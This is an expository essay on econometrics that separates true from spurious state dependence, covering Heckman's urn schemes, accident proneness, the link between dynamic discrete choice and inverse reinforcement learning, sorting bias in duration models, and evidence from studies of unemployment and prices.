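# Spurious state dependence from ignored differences between demonstrators

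## Two explanations for persistent behaviour, and the models used to study it

People who have done something before are usually more likely to do it than people who have not. A worker who was unemployed last year is more likely than others to be unemployed this year, and a woman who held a job last year is more likely to hold one now. This has two possible explanations. Either the experience changed the person, or the person was already more prone to that outcome and the experience had no effect.

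Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, defined the terms econometricians use for the two cases. Under *true state dependence*, experiencing an event changes the preferences, prices or constraints that affect later choices, so an otherwise identical person who had not experienced the event would later behave differently. *Spurious state dependence* arises when people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that affect their chance of experiencing the event but are not influenced by it. If an analyst does not control for these differences, past experience will predict future experience, but only because it is a proxy for them. A person's *type* is a lasting characteristic of this kind, which affects choices and is missing from the data.

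It can matter a lot which explanation is right. Heckman gives the example of a dispute among economists in the 1970s. Phelps argued that short-term policies against unemployment also lower it in the long run, because people who stay in work keep gaining experience that makes them employable. Cripps and Tarling assumed instead that people differ in how prone they are to unemployment and that a spell out of work does not change this, in which case short-term policies would not reduce long-term unemployment. On both views, people who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year, so that fact alone cannot show which view is right.

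An invented example shows how strong the spurious pattern can be. Each day, everyone in a group chooses between locations A and B. Half of them choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, regardless of where they were the day before. Of the people at A on a given day, nine in ten come from the first half, so the share at A again the next day is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Among the people at B, the share at A the next day is only 0.18. Yesterday's location therefore appears to have a strong influence on today's, although it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

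### Four urns

Heckman used four urn schemes to distinguish the possibilities. Each person has an urn of red and black balls and draws one ball per period. If the ball is red, the event happens to them.

In his first scheme, all urns have the same mix and everyone puts the ball back after each draw. Someone who has drawn ten reds in a row therefore has the same chance of red next time as someone who has drawn none, so the regularity never appears.

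The second scheme still draws with replacement, but the mix of colours differs from urn to urn. A record with many reds is now evidence that the person's urn is rich in red, so it raises the observer's estimate of that person's chance of drawing red, although the chance itself stays the same. The two-location example is a case of this scheme with two kinds of urn. After two days at A, the chance that a person is at A on the third day is about 0.89. After one day at A and one at B, it is 0.5, whichever came first. The order makes no difference because the urn never changes, so an old draw is as good evidence as a recent one.

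The third scheme has true state dependence. Everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to it, while drawing a black ball adds nothing. Suppose each urn starts with one ball of each colour and every red draw adds one red ball. After a first red, the chance of another red is 2/3, while after a first black the chance of red is still 1/2, so two people who started out identical can come to differ by chance. The order of draws also matters. Red then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and black then red has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, whereas the two sequences would be equally likely if each urn's mix were fixed.

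Heckman described two variants of this scheme. In one, a black draw removes all the red balls added during the latest run of reds, so the effect of experience lasts only as long as the spell does. In the other, only the first red of a run adds balls. This matches a fixed cost of entering the labour force. A woman who has already paid it is more likely to stay in work, but her chance of staying is the same after ten years in work as after two.

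In the fourth scheme, everyone starts with the same urn again, and after each draw, whatever its colour, a random portion of the balls is swapped for balls from a much larger urn, so the urns come to differ by chance. Past draws help to predict future ones because some of the old balls remain, and recent draws help more than distant ones. An observer could easily mistake this for a habit that fades with time. But no draw affects what is in the urn, so there is no true state dependence. Heckman stressed that true state dependence requires the urn to change *as a result of* the draw, so a change alone is not enough to establish it.

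Real behaviour can combine several of these mechanisms. Heckman built a model that includes all four schemes as special cases and fitted it to data on married women's employment. Poor control for differences between the women greatly inflated the apparent effect of past work on their current employment.

### An older puzzle about accidents

Statisticians had met the problem decades earlier, in counts of accidents. During the First World War, British investigators recorded the accidents of women making six-inch shells. If every woman had faced the same constant risk, the counts should have followed the Poisson distribution, the standard description of random events. Instead, according to Haight's *Accident Proneness* (2001), 447 women had no accident where the Poisson distribution predicted 406, and 26 had three or more where it predicted 8. The negative binomial distribution came much closer,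 predicting 442 and 21.

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, asked when uneven counts like these are good evidence that some people or households are especially at risk. To explain the accident figures, they proposed that each woman's accidents followed a Poisson distribution with her own rate. If those rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible, skewed curve) across the workforce, the accident counts follow a negative binomial distribution. This is the second urn scheme in another form. Other writers soon called a worker's rate her "accident proneness".

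Haight credits Irwin with showing in 1941 that "contagion", where each accident makes the next more likely, leads to the same negative binomial. The good fit therefore could not distinguish between the two explanations. Feller (1943), in *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions*, placed the distributions of Greenwood and Yule and of the mathematician George Pólya, who had worked on contagion, in a single class. Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalled the "little shock" that he and Grace Bates felt on finding that, for a single year, a model in which drivers differ and accidents are not contagious gives the same distribution as one in which drivers are identical and accidents are contagious. Neyman wrote that the two can be told apart by also counting each driver's accidents in the following year. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions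 to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, took up the distinction in the second part of their study, and Heckman credits them with showing that telling the two explanations apart requires the histories of individuals.

Individual histories are necessary, then, but not always enough. In the classical version of Pólya's urn, drawing a ball of either colour adds another ball of that colour. Starting from one ball of each colour, every possible sequence of draws has exactly the probability it would have if each person kept a fixed chance of red for life, picked at random between 0 and 1. No history, however long, can show which explanation is true. Nerlove (2014), in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, concluded that economists cannot separate the effects of past experience from other unobserved differences without ad hoc assumptions that have no economic content. That seems too strong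 for urns, since the order of the draws in Heckman's third scheme does rule out urns with a fixed mix. But Nerlove is right that separating the two depends on which alternatives the analyst is prepared to exclude.

Even where types exist, they may not matter much. Haight reports a 1952 study by Adelstein that followed shunters on the South African railways for eleven years. It found some evidence that the men differed in proneness to accidents, but the correlations between their accidents in different periods were small, and chance accounted for most of the differences in their records.

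### Inferring rewards from choices

Urn models describe how often people do things, but not why. Two methods, *dynamic discrete choice* in economics and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) in machine learning, try to infer the reasons from records of behaviour. In both, an analyst observes *demonstrators*, the people or agents whose behaviour is recorded, and looks for the reward that would make their behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they have converged on nearly the same mathematics.

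The shared framework is the Markov decision process. In each period a demonstrator is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. The next state is *s*′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), the transition probability. The reward r(s, a) is the payoff from taking action *a* in state *s*; economists call it utility. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward next period counts relative to the same reward now. The demonstrator chooses actions so as to maximise the expected value of

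r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the subscripts number the periods. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

Taken literally, this framework implies that everyone in the same state should do the same thing, because each state generally has one best action. In real data, they never do. In 1987, Rust introduced the econometric remedy of giving every action an extra payoff ε(a) that the demonstrator sees but the analyst does not, so that the full payoff is r(s, a) + ε(a). These *shocks* make a deliberate choice look random to the analyst.

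Researchers usually assume that the shocks are independent across actions and follow an extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution with mean zero and scale σ, where a larger σ means larger shocks. They do this for convenience, because the maximum of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable (proved in Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*), which gives exact formulas where most other distributions need heavy computation.

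Let V(s) be the expected value of being in state *s* before the period's shocks arrive, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action *a* there and behaving optimally ever after, leaving out the current shock. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σₓ exp(Q(s, x)/σ)

The sum in the first line runs over possible next states *s*′, and the one in the second line runs over the available actions *x*. Together the two lines form the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q(s, x) where the second line has the logarithm of summed exponentials, which is a smoothed version of that maximum and approaches it as σ shrinks to zero.

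The demonstrator takes whichever action has the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Averaging over the shocks gives the *softmax rule*, which economists know as the multinomial logit:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σₓ exp(Q(s, x)/σ)

With two actions, the log odds are the gap in Q divided by σ. For the people who choose location A with probability 0.9, the gap in favour of A is σ log 9, or about 2.2σ. For the other half, it is about −2.2σ. Today's location has no consequences for tomorrow in that example, so these gaps in Q are also gaps in reward.

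The same rule also follows from *maximum causal entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. The analyst picks some measurable features of behaviour, such as the time and distance of a driver's route, and looks for a policy whose expected discounted totals of those features match the demonstrators' totals. Many policies can match them, so the analyst chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning the one whose actions are as random as the match allows. This avoids assuming more structure than is needed to fit the data. Each matching constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the corresponding feature's weight in a reward function. The resulting policy is the softmax rule, with Q and V from the soft Bellman equation.

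A taste for randomness gives the same answer as hidden payoffs, which we can see from a single state. Suppose someone picks probabilities q(a) to maximise the average of Q(s, a) plus σ times the entropy, −Σ q(a) log q(a). Setting the derivative to zero makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is the softmax rule, and the maximum is σ log Σₓ exp(Q(s, x)/σ). This equals V(s), the expected value of the best action when the hidden payoffs are Gumbel shocks. If both models give the same V in every state, they also give the same Q, so the two calculations agree.

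In dynamic discrete choice, a demonstrator takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is unusually high. The average shock when the demonstrator takes action a in state s is −σ log π(a | s). Averaging this over actions drawn from the policy gives σ times the policy's entropy, so the entropy bonus in IRL equals the expected hidden payoff in dynamic discrete choice.

Kang states as a theorem that, once the shocks and the entropy bonus are on the same scale, the same reward and discount factor produce the same policy and the same probability for every recorded sequence of states and actions. Researchers therefore cannot tell from such records which explanation is true. Rawat and Rust add that the two methods also give the same estimates, because the model's feature totals match the demonstrators' when the likelihood is at its maximum. As economists, they doubt that people care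 about the entropy of their own choices, but whether people do makes no difference to the recorded data. Under either method, many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Because the methods are equivalent, any bias that ignored types cause in one also occurs in the other.

### The assumption that a lasting type breaks

These formulas rest on one more assumption, *conditional independence*. Given today's state, shocks and action, the probability of tomorrow's state and shocks must split into two factors,

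p(s′ | s, a) × g(ε′ | s′)

where g is the distribution of tomorrow's shocks ε′. The first factor lets today's shocks affect tomorrow's state only through the action they led to. Under the second, tomorrow's shocks may depend on tomorrow's recorded state and on nothing else, so each period's shocks are a fresh draw. Rawat and Rust call this "another restrictive assumption driven by computational considerations", and note that the methods which let shocks persist remain burdensome. In the IRL version the restriction is less visible but just as strong, because the policy depends on the recorded state alone. Kang's set-up has all the data come from a single expert policy.

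A lasting type violates conditional independence, the assumption that once the state is known, the rest of a person's history does not improve the forecast of their payoffs. Someone who likes location A today will still like it next month. If the data leave out that preference, it becomes part of the shock every day. Choosing A today is then evidence of a high payoff from A tomorrow, even for an analyst who already knows tomorrow's recorded state.

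Heckman's second and fourth schemes break the assumption, even though they have no true state dependence. The third scheme, where the urn changes with each draw, does not, because the analyst can record the number of red balls as part of the state, and the draws are independent given that number. In the two-location example, suppose the analyst records yesterday's location as the state. In the data, people choose A with probability 0.82 after a day at A and 0.18 after a day at B. The standard model has no types to explain the gap, and the two states differ only in where the person was yesterday, so the fitted reward has to depend on that.

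## Why the average exit rate falls when no individual's does

The time someone has already spent in a state is evidence of their type, just as yesterday's location was in the two-location example, and ignoring types leads to the same kind of mistake. Economists call an unbroken stretch of time in one state a *spell*. The *exit rate*, or *hazard*, is the probability of leaving the state now for someone still in it. The hazard shows *negative duration dependence* if it falls as the spell goes on, and positive if it rises. *Duration Models* (van den Berg, 2000) lists periods of unemployment, strikes, marriages and wars among the spells that researchers have studied this way.

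Falling hazards are common. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015), in *The Proportional Hazard Model*, point out that the longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to return to it soon, and that the longer they have been in work, the less likely they are to lose their jobs. Firms are likewise less likely to change a price the longer they have left it alone. Time itself could cause this, since people out of work, for instance, may lose skills or hope. But the average hazard would also fall if each person or firm had a constant hazard, as long as those hazards differed.

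### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 people enter a state on the same day. Half are fast leavers, who leave with probability 0.5 in each month they remain. The other half are slow leavers, who leave with probability 0.1 in each month they remain. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Month | Fast leavers still there | Slow leavers still there | Leave this month | Pooled exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
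| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 340 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 250 | 810 | 206 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 125 | 729 | 135 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 63 | 656 | 97 | 0.135 |
| 6 | 31 | 590 | 75 | 0.120 |

An analyst who cannot tell the two groups apart sees only the pooled rate, which falls by almost half in three months. It falls only because the mix of people changes, since each person's chance of leaving stays the same. Fast leavers are half of the group in month 1 and 15% of those who remain in month 4. This is *sorting*, in which different types come to be over-represented in different states. Labour economists usually call it *dynamic selection*.

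The monthly fall in the pooled rate depends on how much the remaining people's exit rates differ. When individual rates are constant, next month's pooled rate is m − v/(1 − m), where m is this month's pooled rate and v is the variance of individual rates among those still there. In month 1 everyone's rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, so v is 0.04 and the pooled rate falls by 0.04/0.7 = 0.057, from 0.300 to 0.243. As the fast leavers go, the variance shrinks and the fall slows. The pooled rate is 0.101 by month 12 and never drops below 0.1.

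This is Heckman's second urn scheme again, except that people leave the game when they first draw a red ball. Everyone still playing after three months has drawn three black balls in a row, so their records are identical. In the two-location example an analyst could compare people with different histories, but with a single spell per person, the analyst knows only how long it has lasted.

### The sign of the bias

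More generally, suppose that each person has a fixed type θ > 0 and a hazard of θλ(t) after a time t in the state. Time is now continuous, so a hazard is a rate per month, not a probability. The function λ(t), the *baseline hazard*, is the same for everyone and contains all the true duration dependence. If it is constant, so is every individual's hazard. A person with twice the θ has twice the hazard at every duration. Economists call this the *mixed proportional hazard model*.

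Write Λ(t) for the total of λ from the start of the spell up to t. A person of type θ is still there at t with probability exp(−θΛ(t)). The pooled hazard h(t) is the rate at which people leave at t, divided by the share who are still there. If E₀ stands for an average over everyone who entered, then

h(t) = E₀[θ λ(t) exp(−θΛ(t))] / E₀[exp(−θΛ(t))] = λ(t) M(t)

where M(t) = E[θ | still there at t] is the average type among the people who remain.

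What we need next is the change in M(t), which is the ratio of E₀[θ exp(−θΛ(t))] to E₀[exp(−θΛ(t))]. As time passes, each exponential shrinks at the proportional rate θλ(t). Differentiating the ratio therefore gives

M′(t) = −λ(t) (E[θ² | still there at t] − M(t)²) = −λ(t) Var(θ | still there at t)

and the product rule, applied to h(t) = λ(t) M(t), gives

h′(t) = λ′(t) M(t) − λ(t)² Var(θ | still there at t)

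The term with λ′(t) is the true change in the hazards of the people who remain, and the variance term is the effect of sorting. The variance is positive unless everyone left is of the same type, so a mix of ignored types always makes the pooled hazard fall faster, or rise more slowly, than the hazards of the people it describes.

Ignored differences between people can even hide a rising hazard. If each person's chance of leaving in the worked example grows by a tenth every month, the pooled rate still falls from 0.300 in month 1 to 0.171 in month 6, although every individual's chance is by then 61% higher than at the start. The pooled rate doesn't begin to rise until month 7. A rising pooled hazard is therefore good evidence that at least some people's hazards are rising, but a falling one, on its own, is little evidence of how individual hazards are changing.

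The form θλ(t) keeps the algebra short, but the sign of the bias doesn't depend on it. Heckman's lecture notes *Multistate Duration Models* (2023) prove the result for individual hazards of any shape. In effect, his formula sets the slope of the pooled hazard equal to the average slope of the hazards of those still there, minus the variance of those hazards. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here means that a variance cannot be negative.

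Several researchers worked with the same model at about the same time for different purposes, so it is easy to credit the wrong people. Lancaster (1979), in *Econometric Methods for the Duration of Unemployment*, proposed a formula for the distribution of unemployment spells to study how job seekers' chances vary over time. Abbring and van den Berg (2006), in *The Unobserved Heterogeneity Distribution in Duration Analysis*, report that Lancaster specified and estimated a proportional hazard model with a multiplicative type and assumed that types follow a gamma distribution. Also in 1979, Nickell assumed a discrete distribution, and Vaupel and colleagues brought the model into demography with gamma types.

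Knowing the direction of the bias does not tell a researcher its size. Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, showed that estimates can depend heavily on which distribution of types the researcher assumes, and they proposed an estimator that does not need such an assumption. But in their 2015 draft, Alvarez and colleagues tried several distributions on American price data and Austrian employment data and got much the same results each time.

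### Why the types of those who remain tend towards a gamma distribution

The average type M(t) falls over time at a rate that depends on the starting distribution of types, which nobody records. Abbring and van den Berg showed that this distribution matters less and less as time passes. Among the people still there at t, the weight on type θ is its starting weight multiplied by exp(−θΛ(t)). As Λ(t) grows, this factor removes nearly everyone except those with very low θ, so only the shape of the starting distribution near zero still matters.

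Suppose that for small v, the share of entrants with a type below v is roughly proportional to v^ρ, for some positive number ρ. The density near zero is then proportional to v^(ρ−1), and among those who remain it is proportional to

v^(ρ−1) exp(−vΛ(t))

which is a gamma density with shape ρ and mean ρ/Λ(t). The exact theorem concerns θ multiplied by Λ(t), because the types themselves shrink towards zero. If the distribution of this product among those who remain settles down at all, the limit is a gamma distribution. It does so if and only if the starting distribution behaves near zero like v^ρ times a factor that changes too slowly to matter. Any density that has a finite positive value at zero, such as the uniform, the exponential or the truncated normal, qualifies with ρ = 1.

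If the baseline hazard is constant, the pooled hazard in such a population eventually falls roughly as ρ/t. For people whose hazards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 a month, where ρ = 1, the pooled hazard starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.193 after five months, already close to 1/t = 0.2. It never levels off, unlike the pooled hazard in the worked example. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution with shape ρ is always 1/√ρ times its mean, so the hazards of the people who remain stay just as varied relative to their average, and sorting keeps lowering that average for as long as anyone is left.

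The worked example behaves differently because its lowest type is above zero. The theorem then applies to each person's excess over the lowest type. With finitely many types, some people have an excess of exactly zero, and eventually they make up nearly everyone who remains. This is the limiting case ρ = 0, in which the pooled hazard settles at the slowest group's hazard.

Convergence is often quick. Abbring and van den Berg tried starting densities that rise, fall, have a single hump or are U-shaped. In most cases, the distribution among those who remained was close to the limit when Λ(t) was only 0.5 or 1, at which point a person of typical type still has a 61% or 37% chance of remaining. But they also constructed a starting distribution for which the error shrinks only like 1/log Λ(t), so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular speed.

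Researchers had mostly chosen the gamma distribution because it gives simple formulas. The theorem provides a better reason, but only for people who have been in the state for some time. On the first day of a spell, types can have any distribution. In a simulation, Abbring and van den Berg drew types from a distribution that resembled one with just two types. A model with gamma types did slightly worse than a two-type model when the sample included all spells from the start, but much better when the sample included only spells that had already lasted a certain time.

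All of this assumes that hazards have the form θλ(t), and van den Berg warns that economic theory does not generally lead to that form.

### How much of the decline is sorting: prices

Since h(t) = λ(t) M(t), an estimate of M(t) measures how much sorting alone has lowered the pooled hazard. Price data are good for estimating M(t) because shops change the price of the same product many times, and repeated spells help to separate M(t) from λ(t).

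In *Consistent Evidence on Duration Dependence of Price Changes*, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2021) used weekly store records for 30 categories of mostly packaged goods, such as razor blades, coffee and frozen pizza. They treated each combination of bar code and retailer as a separate product with its own lasting type, and counted the weeks between price changes. This gave them more than 21 million products. The average type, M(t), was set to 1 at the start of a spell and fell to 0.4 within 20 weeks and to 0.3 after a year. If every product had kept a constant chance of a price change, sorting would have cut the pooled hazard by 60% in those 20 weeks.

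On these estimates, sorting explains only part of the fall, because the baseline hazard also declined between weeks 2 and 60, apart from a spike at about one year. In Calvo's standard model, each firm has a constant chance of changing its price, while in models where firms pay a fixed cost to change a price, the hazard rises with time. Sorting could make either kind of behaviour look like a falling hazard, but it would not explain the decline in the baseline.

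Some of the remaining decline in the hazard seems to come from temporary sales. The baseline hazard was much flatter for price increases followed by another increase than for price cuts followed by an increase, a group that includes sales. A sale price and a regular price can be two spells of the same product. If sale prices are short-lived and regular ones are not, a model that gives each product a single lasting type will treat the difference as an effect of time. Part of the remaining decline may therefore also be sorting, among spells rather than products.

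The estimated amount of sorting also depends on the method and the data. Alvarez and colleagues found that the average type had fallen to 0.48 after six months with a more conventional estimator, and to 0.37 with their own. Fougère, Le Bihan and Sevestre had earlier found very little sorting within almost 400 categories of French consumer prices. Alvarez and colleagues suspect this is because the French data were monthly and had about a thousandth as many spells per category, which would make differences between products hard to detect.

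The 2021 working paper argued that economists studying monetary policy can safely treat all firms as identical, as long as they give them the pooled hazard. The published version, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2025), instead concludes that differences between firms have economically meaningful implications for how output responds to a monetary shock.

For unemployment, the proportional model may be a source of error. In their 2015 draft, Alvarez and colleagues tested it on prices and Austrian employment records, using two spells for each product or person, and rejected it for both. To see how much this failure matters, they fitted the model to artificial data generated from other plausible models. For prices, the estimated baseline hazard was very close to the true one. For employment, they assumed that each worker's hazard first rises and then falls, peaking at different times for different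 workers. There, the proportional model vastly understated the role of differences between people.

### What job seekers expect

Studies of ordinary unemployment records disagree about how much of the decline in job finding comes from sorting, as Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) describe in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*. Machin and Manning reviewed the European studies and found little sign of duration dependence once researchers had controlled for people's recorded characteristics. Imbens and Lynch followed 5,000 young Americans and found that job-finding rates fell with time out of work, even with detailed controls.

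Unemployed people know things about their own prospects that no record contains, so their forecasts may reveal part of their type. In *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021) compared job seekers' stated chances of finding work with what happened. The forecasts predicted job finding well, from which the researchers inferred that job seekers differ a great deal in their true chances and that the resulting sorting explains most of the observed decline.

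The same people did not lower their forecasts as they stayed unemployed longer. We would expect this if each person's chances stayed the same, but it is weak evidence because job seekers were too optimistic on average, especially the long-term unemployed. Someone whose chances were getting worse might not have noticed. The argument for sorting rests on the finding that people with higher forecasts found jobs sooner, which can be true even if everyone is too optimistic.

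Job seekers' forecasts also differed less from person to person than their true chances of finding work did. People who don't realise their prospects are poor will search in ways that don't suit their situation. Using a model fitted to the data, Mueller and colleagues estimated that such mistaken beliefs account for more than 10% of long-term unemployment.

### Experiments with fictitious job applicants

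An experiment can rule out sorting by randomly assigning the length of a spell of unemployment. Kroft and colleagues sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to about 3,000 real postings for sales, customer service, administrative support and clerical jobs in the 100 largest metropolitan areas of the United States. Some applicants were employed, and the rest had been out of work for a randomly chosen 1 to 36 months. The researchers knew everything the employers knew about each applicant, so unrecorded differences could not explain the results.

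The share of applications that led to a callback (an invitation to an interview) fell from about 7% after one month of unemployment to about 4% after eight. More time out of work after that made almost no difference. A true effect of duration can therefore produce the same steep early fall and plateau that sorting produced in the worked example, so the shape of a pooled hazard is a poor guide to its cause.

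Hidden types are still part of the explanation. Kroft and colleagues think that employers treat a long spell as a sign that other firms have interviewed the applicant and found something wrong. If so, a good but unlucky worker gets fewer interviews because employers know about sorting. This would be true state dependence, since the same person would have done better with a shorter spell, but it would disappear if employers could see each applicant's quality. In support, Kroft and colleagues found that callbacks fell more steeply in cities where labour was scarce. A long spell is more revealing there, because a good worker should have found a job quickly. They argue that skill loss over time would not easily explain this pattern.

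For the same reason, they doubt that it makes sense to divide a decline neatly into a part due to types and a part due to duration. Such a division can still describe what happened in a given labour market, but it would be a mistake to read the duration part as the decline that would remain if all workers were alike.

Two earlier experiments support the American result, but others only partly agree or find no effect. Oberholzer-Gee found in Switzerland that people out of work for two and a half years were far less likely to get an interview than applicants with a job, and Eriksson and Rooth found in Sweden that nine months or more out of work reduced callbacks for low- and medium-skill jobs. But *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2016) found no relationship between callbacks and time out of work. Its fictitious applicants were experienced,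 college-educated women seeking administrative support jobs. *Whom Do Employers Want?* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2019), a larger account of this line of work, reported fewer callbacks for applicants out of work for 52 weeks, but no relationship among those with spells of 24 weeks or less.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kroft and colleagues, in which most of the fall came within the first eight months. Differences between the applicants might explain the discrepancy, and Farber's team varied their applicants' ages partly to test this. In the working-paper version, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018) admitted that they could not reconcile the earlier results on duration. Together, the experiments make it likely that very long spells put off some employers, but they do not show whether a few months out of work do any harm.

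Callbacks also don't always lead to jobs, so if employers mostly skip interviews that would have ended in rejection, callbacks could fall a lot while job finding falls only a little. A 2019 theoretical study by Jarosch and Pilossoph supports this. In their model, employers judge applicants by how long they have been out of work, and sorting on qualities that researchers cannot see almost fully explains the fall in callbacks measured in experiments.

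### New evidence from Sweden and Switzerland

Two recent studies follow job seekers month by month, using reports that unemployed people must file to keep their benefits. They reach quite different conclusions.

Cederlöf and Roman (2025), in *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, analysed 2.4 million monthly reports from Sweden, which list the jobs people applied for and the dates of their interviews. Over the first year of unemployment, the pooled callback rate fell by about 6% a month. When they compared each person only with themselves earlier in the spell, the rate fell by about 0.8% a month. Over eleven months, the pooled rate halves, while an individual's falls by less than a tenth. Cederlöf and Roman concluded that only 10–14% of the decline is true duration dependence. They argue that under certain conditions the share is similar for the decline in job finding, in line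 with recent work by Mueller and Spinnewijn.

Lalive, Osikominu and colleagues (2026), in *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job*, digitised nearly 59,000 monthly search diaries from five Swiss cantons, covering more than 600,000 applications by about 15,000 people. The share who found a job in a given month fell from 7% in the first month to 4.5% in months 12 to 15. They attribute 61% of this fall to true duration dependence and 39% to differences between people. In an earlier version, Zuchuat, Lalive and colleagues (2023) put the split at 55% and 45%.

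Part of the gap arises because the Swedish figure covers only how employers respond, while the Swiss one also includes how hard people search. In the Swiss study, fewer applications account for 35% of the decline in job finding, and fewer job offers from employers account for 26%. The 26% is closest to what Cederlöf and Roman measured, but it is still about twice their figure.

The studies also disagree about how search effort changes, and here sorting can push the average up rather than down. The derivation above fixes the sign of the bias only for the exit rate. In both Sweden and Switzerland, the people who stay unemployed longest send more applications than others do, so their growing share of the pool pushes the average up. In Sweden, the pooled average rises during a spell, although individuals do not search more. In Switzerland, it falls only from 11 applications a month to just under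 10, while a given individual's applications fall from 11 to 8.

Cederlöf and Roman at first found that search effort also declined within individuals. They traced the decline to a sharp drop in applications just before people left unemployment, probably because those people had already found a job and were waiting for it to start. When they excluded the last two months of each spell, search effort was flat. They suggest this could help explain why studies of search effort conflict. If the Swiss data contain a similar drop, part of the 35% that Lalive and colleagues attribute to weaker search would be an effect of having already found a job.

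The Swiss team has a technical objection to the Swedish method, which compares people with themselves. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (Zuchuat, 2025), by a member of the team, shows that this comparison can create a spurious trend when the outcome is tied to leaving. Suppose each person has a constant chance of leaving, and we record a 1 in the month they leave and a 0 in each month before. Every completed record is then a run of zeros followed by a 1. Relative to the person's own average, the outcome always jumps at the end, so the chance of leaving seems to rise with time although it is constant. Interviews are subject to a similar but smaller bias, because some of them lead to the job that ends the spell. In simulations designed to resemble the Swiss data, Zuchuat found that the bias can be extremely large for outcomes closely linked to leaving.

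For this reason, Lalive and colleagues controlled for recorded characteristics instead of using such comparisons for interviews and offers. With these controls, the chance of an interview per application fell from 5% to 3.5% over the spell, compared with 5% to 2.5% in the raw data. They called this evidence inconclusive because people with the same recorded characteristics can still differ. The 61% comes from a model, fitted to the data, of how workers search and how firms choose whom to interview. They report that their main conclusion holds under several changes to the model, but acknowledge that several other recent studies, including Ahn and Hamilton's, found differences between people to be the most important reason for the decline.

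Cederlöf and Roman reply that interviews are fairly common in their data and do not bunch at the end of a spell. They suspect that the bunching in the Swiss diaries comes partly from reporting, since the outcome is missing for about 40% of applications and people seem to fill in their diaries more completely once an application succeeds. This only partly answers the objection, because someone who leaves unemployment for a new job has often had an interview shortly before. Any such bias would hide part of a true decline, so the real share of duration dependence in Swedish callbacks is probably somewhat higher than 10–14%.

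## Why past choices seem to cause present ones in pooled data

Many records show people facing the same choice repeatedly, such as whether to work this year or which brand to buy this week. These records contain more information than the length of a single spell, because people can leave a state and return to it. When an analyst pools people of different types, the last choice always helps to predict the next one, even if no choice affects the next. Checking whether it does is the obvious test for true state dependence, but a positive result doesn't establish it.

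In the two-location example, the pooled chance of being at A is 0.82 after a day at A and 0.18 after a day at B. An analyst who regresses today's location on yesterday's estimates the effect of yesterday's choice as 0.64, the difference between these figures, when the true effect is zero.

### How large the spurious effect is

The size of this coefficient depends only on how much people differ. Let y(t) be 1 if a person is at A on day t and 0 otherwise. Let p be that person's probability of choosing A, and p̄ the average of p across everyone. The regression coefficient is the covariance of y(t) and y(t−1) divided by the variance of y(t−1).

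For any one person the two days are independent, so that person is at A on both days with probability p². Across everyone, the covariance is therefore E[p²] − p̄², which is the variance of p. A person picked at random is at A with probability p̄, so the variance of y(t−1) is p̄(1 − p̄). This gives

coefficient = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

In the example, p is either 0.9 or 0.1, always 0.4 from its average of 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

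The denominator is the sum of Var(p), which comes from differences between people, and the average of p(1 − p), which comes from each person's day-to-day randomness. Here these are 0.16 and 0.09. The spurious coefficient is therefore the share of variation in location that is due to lasting differences between people. It is 0 if everyone is alike and 1 if people differ but each one always goes to the same place. Small differences cause little bias. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the coefficient would be only 0.04.

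Adding more history to the regression doesn't remove the spurious effect. If the analyst includes the last k days, each day gets the coefficient r/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the coefficient when only one day is included. With two days, each gets 0.39. With ten, each gets about 0.09, so no single day seems to matter much, but the coefficients add up to 0.95. The past as a whole appears to matter more because a longer record is better evidence of a person's type.

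### The missing intercept

Heckman described the bias as the result of leaving out an intercept for each person. In his simplest version, a woman's work in year t is

d(t) = φ + δ × (number of earlier years worked) + U(t)

where d(t) is 1 if she works and 0 if she does not, φ is her own intercept, δ is the true effect of each earlier year of work, and U(t) is unpredictable. Suppose an analyst fits this equation to many women but gives them all the same intercept. The difference between a woman's φ and the average then becomes part of the error term. Women with a high φ have also worked more in the past, so past work is correlated with the error, and the estimate of δ is too high.

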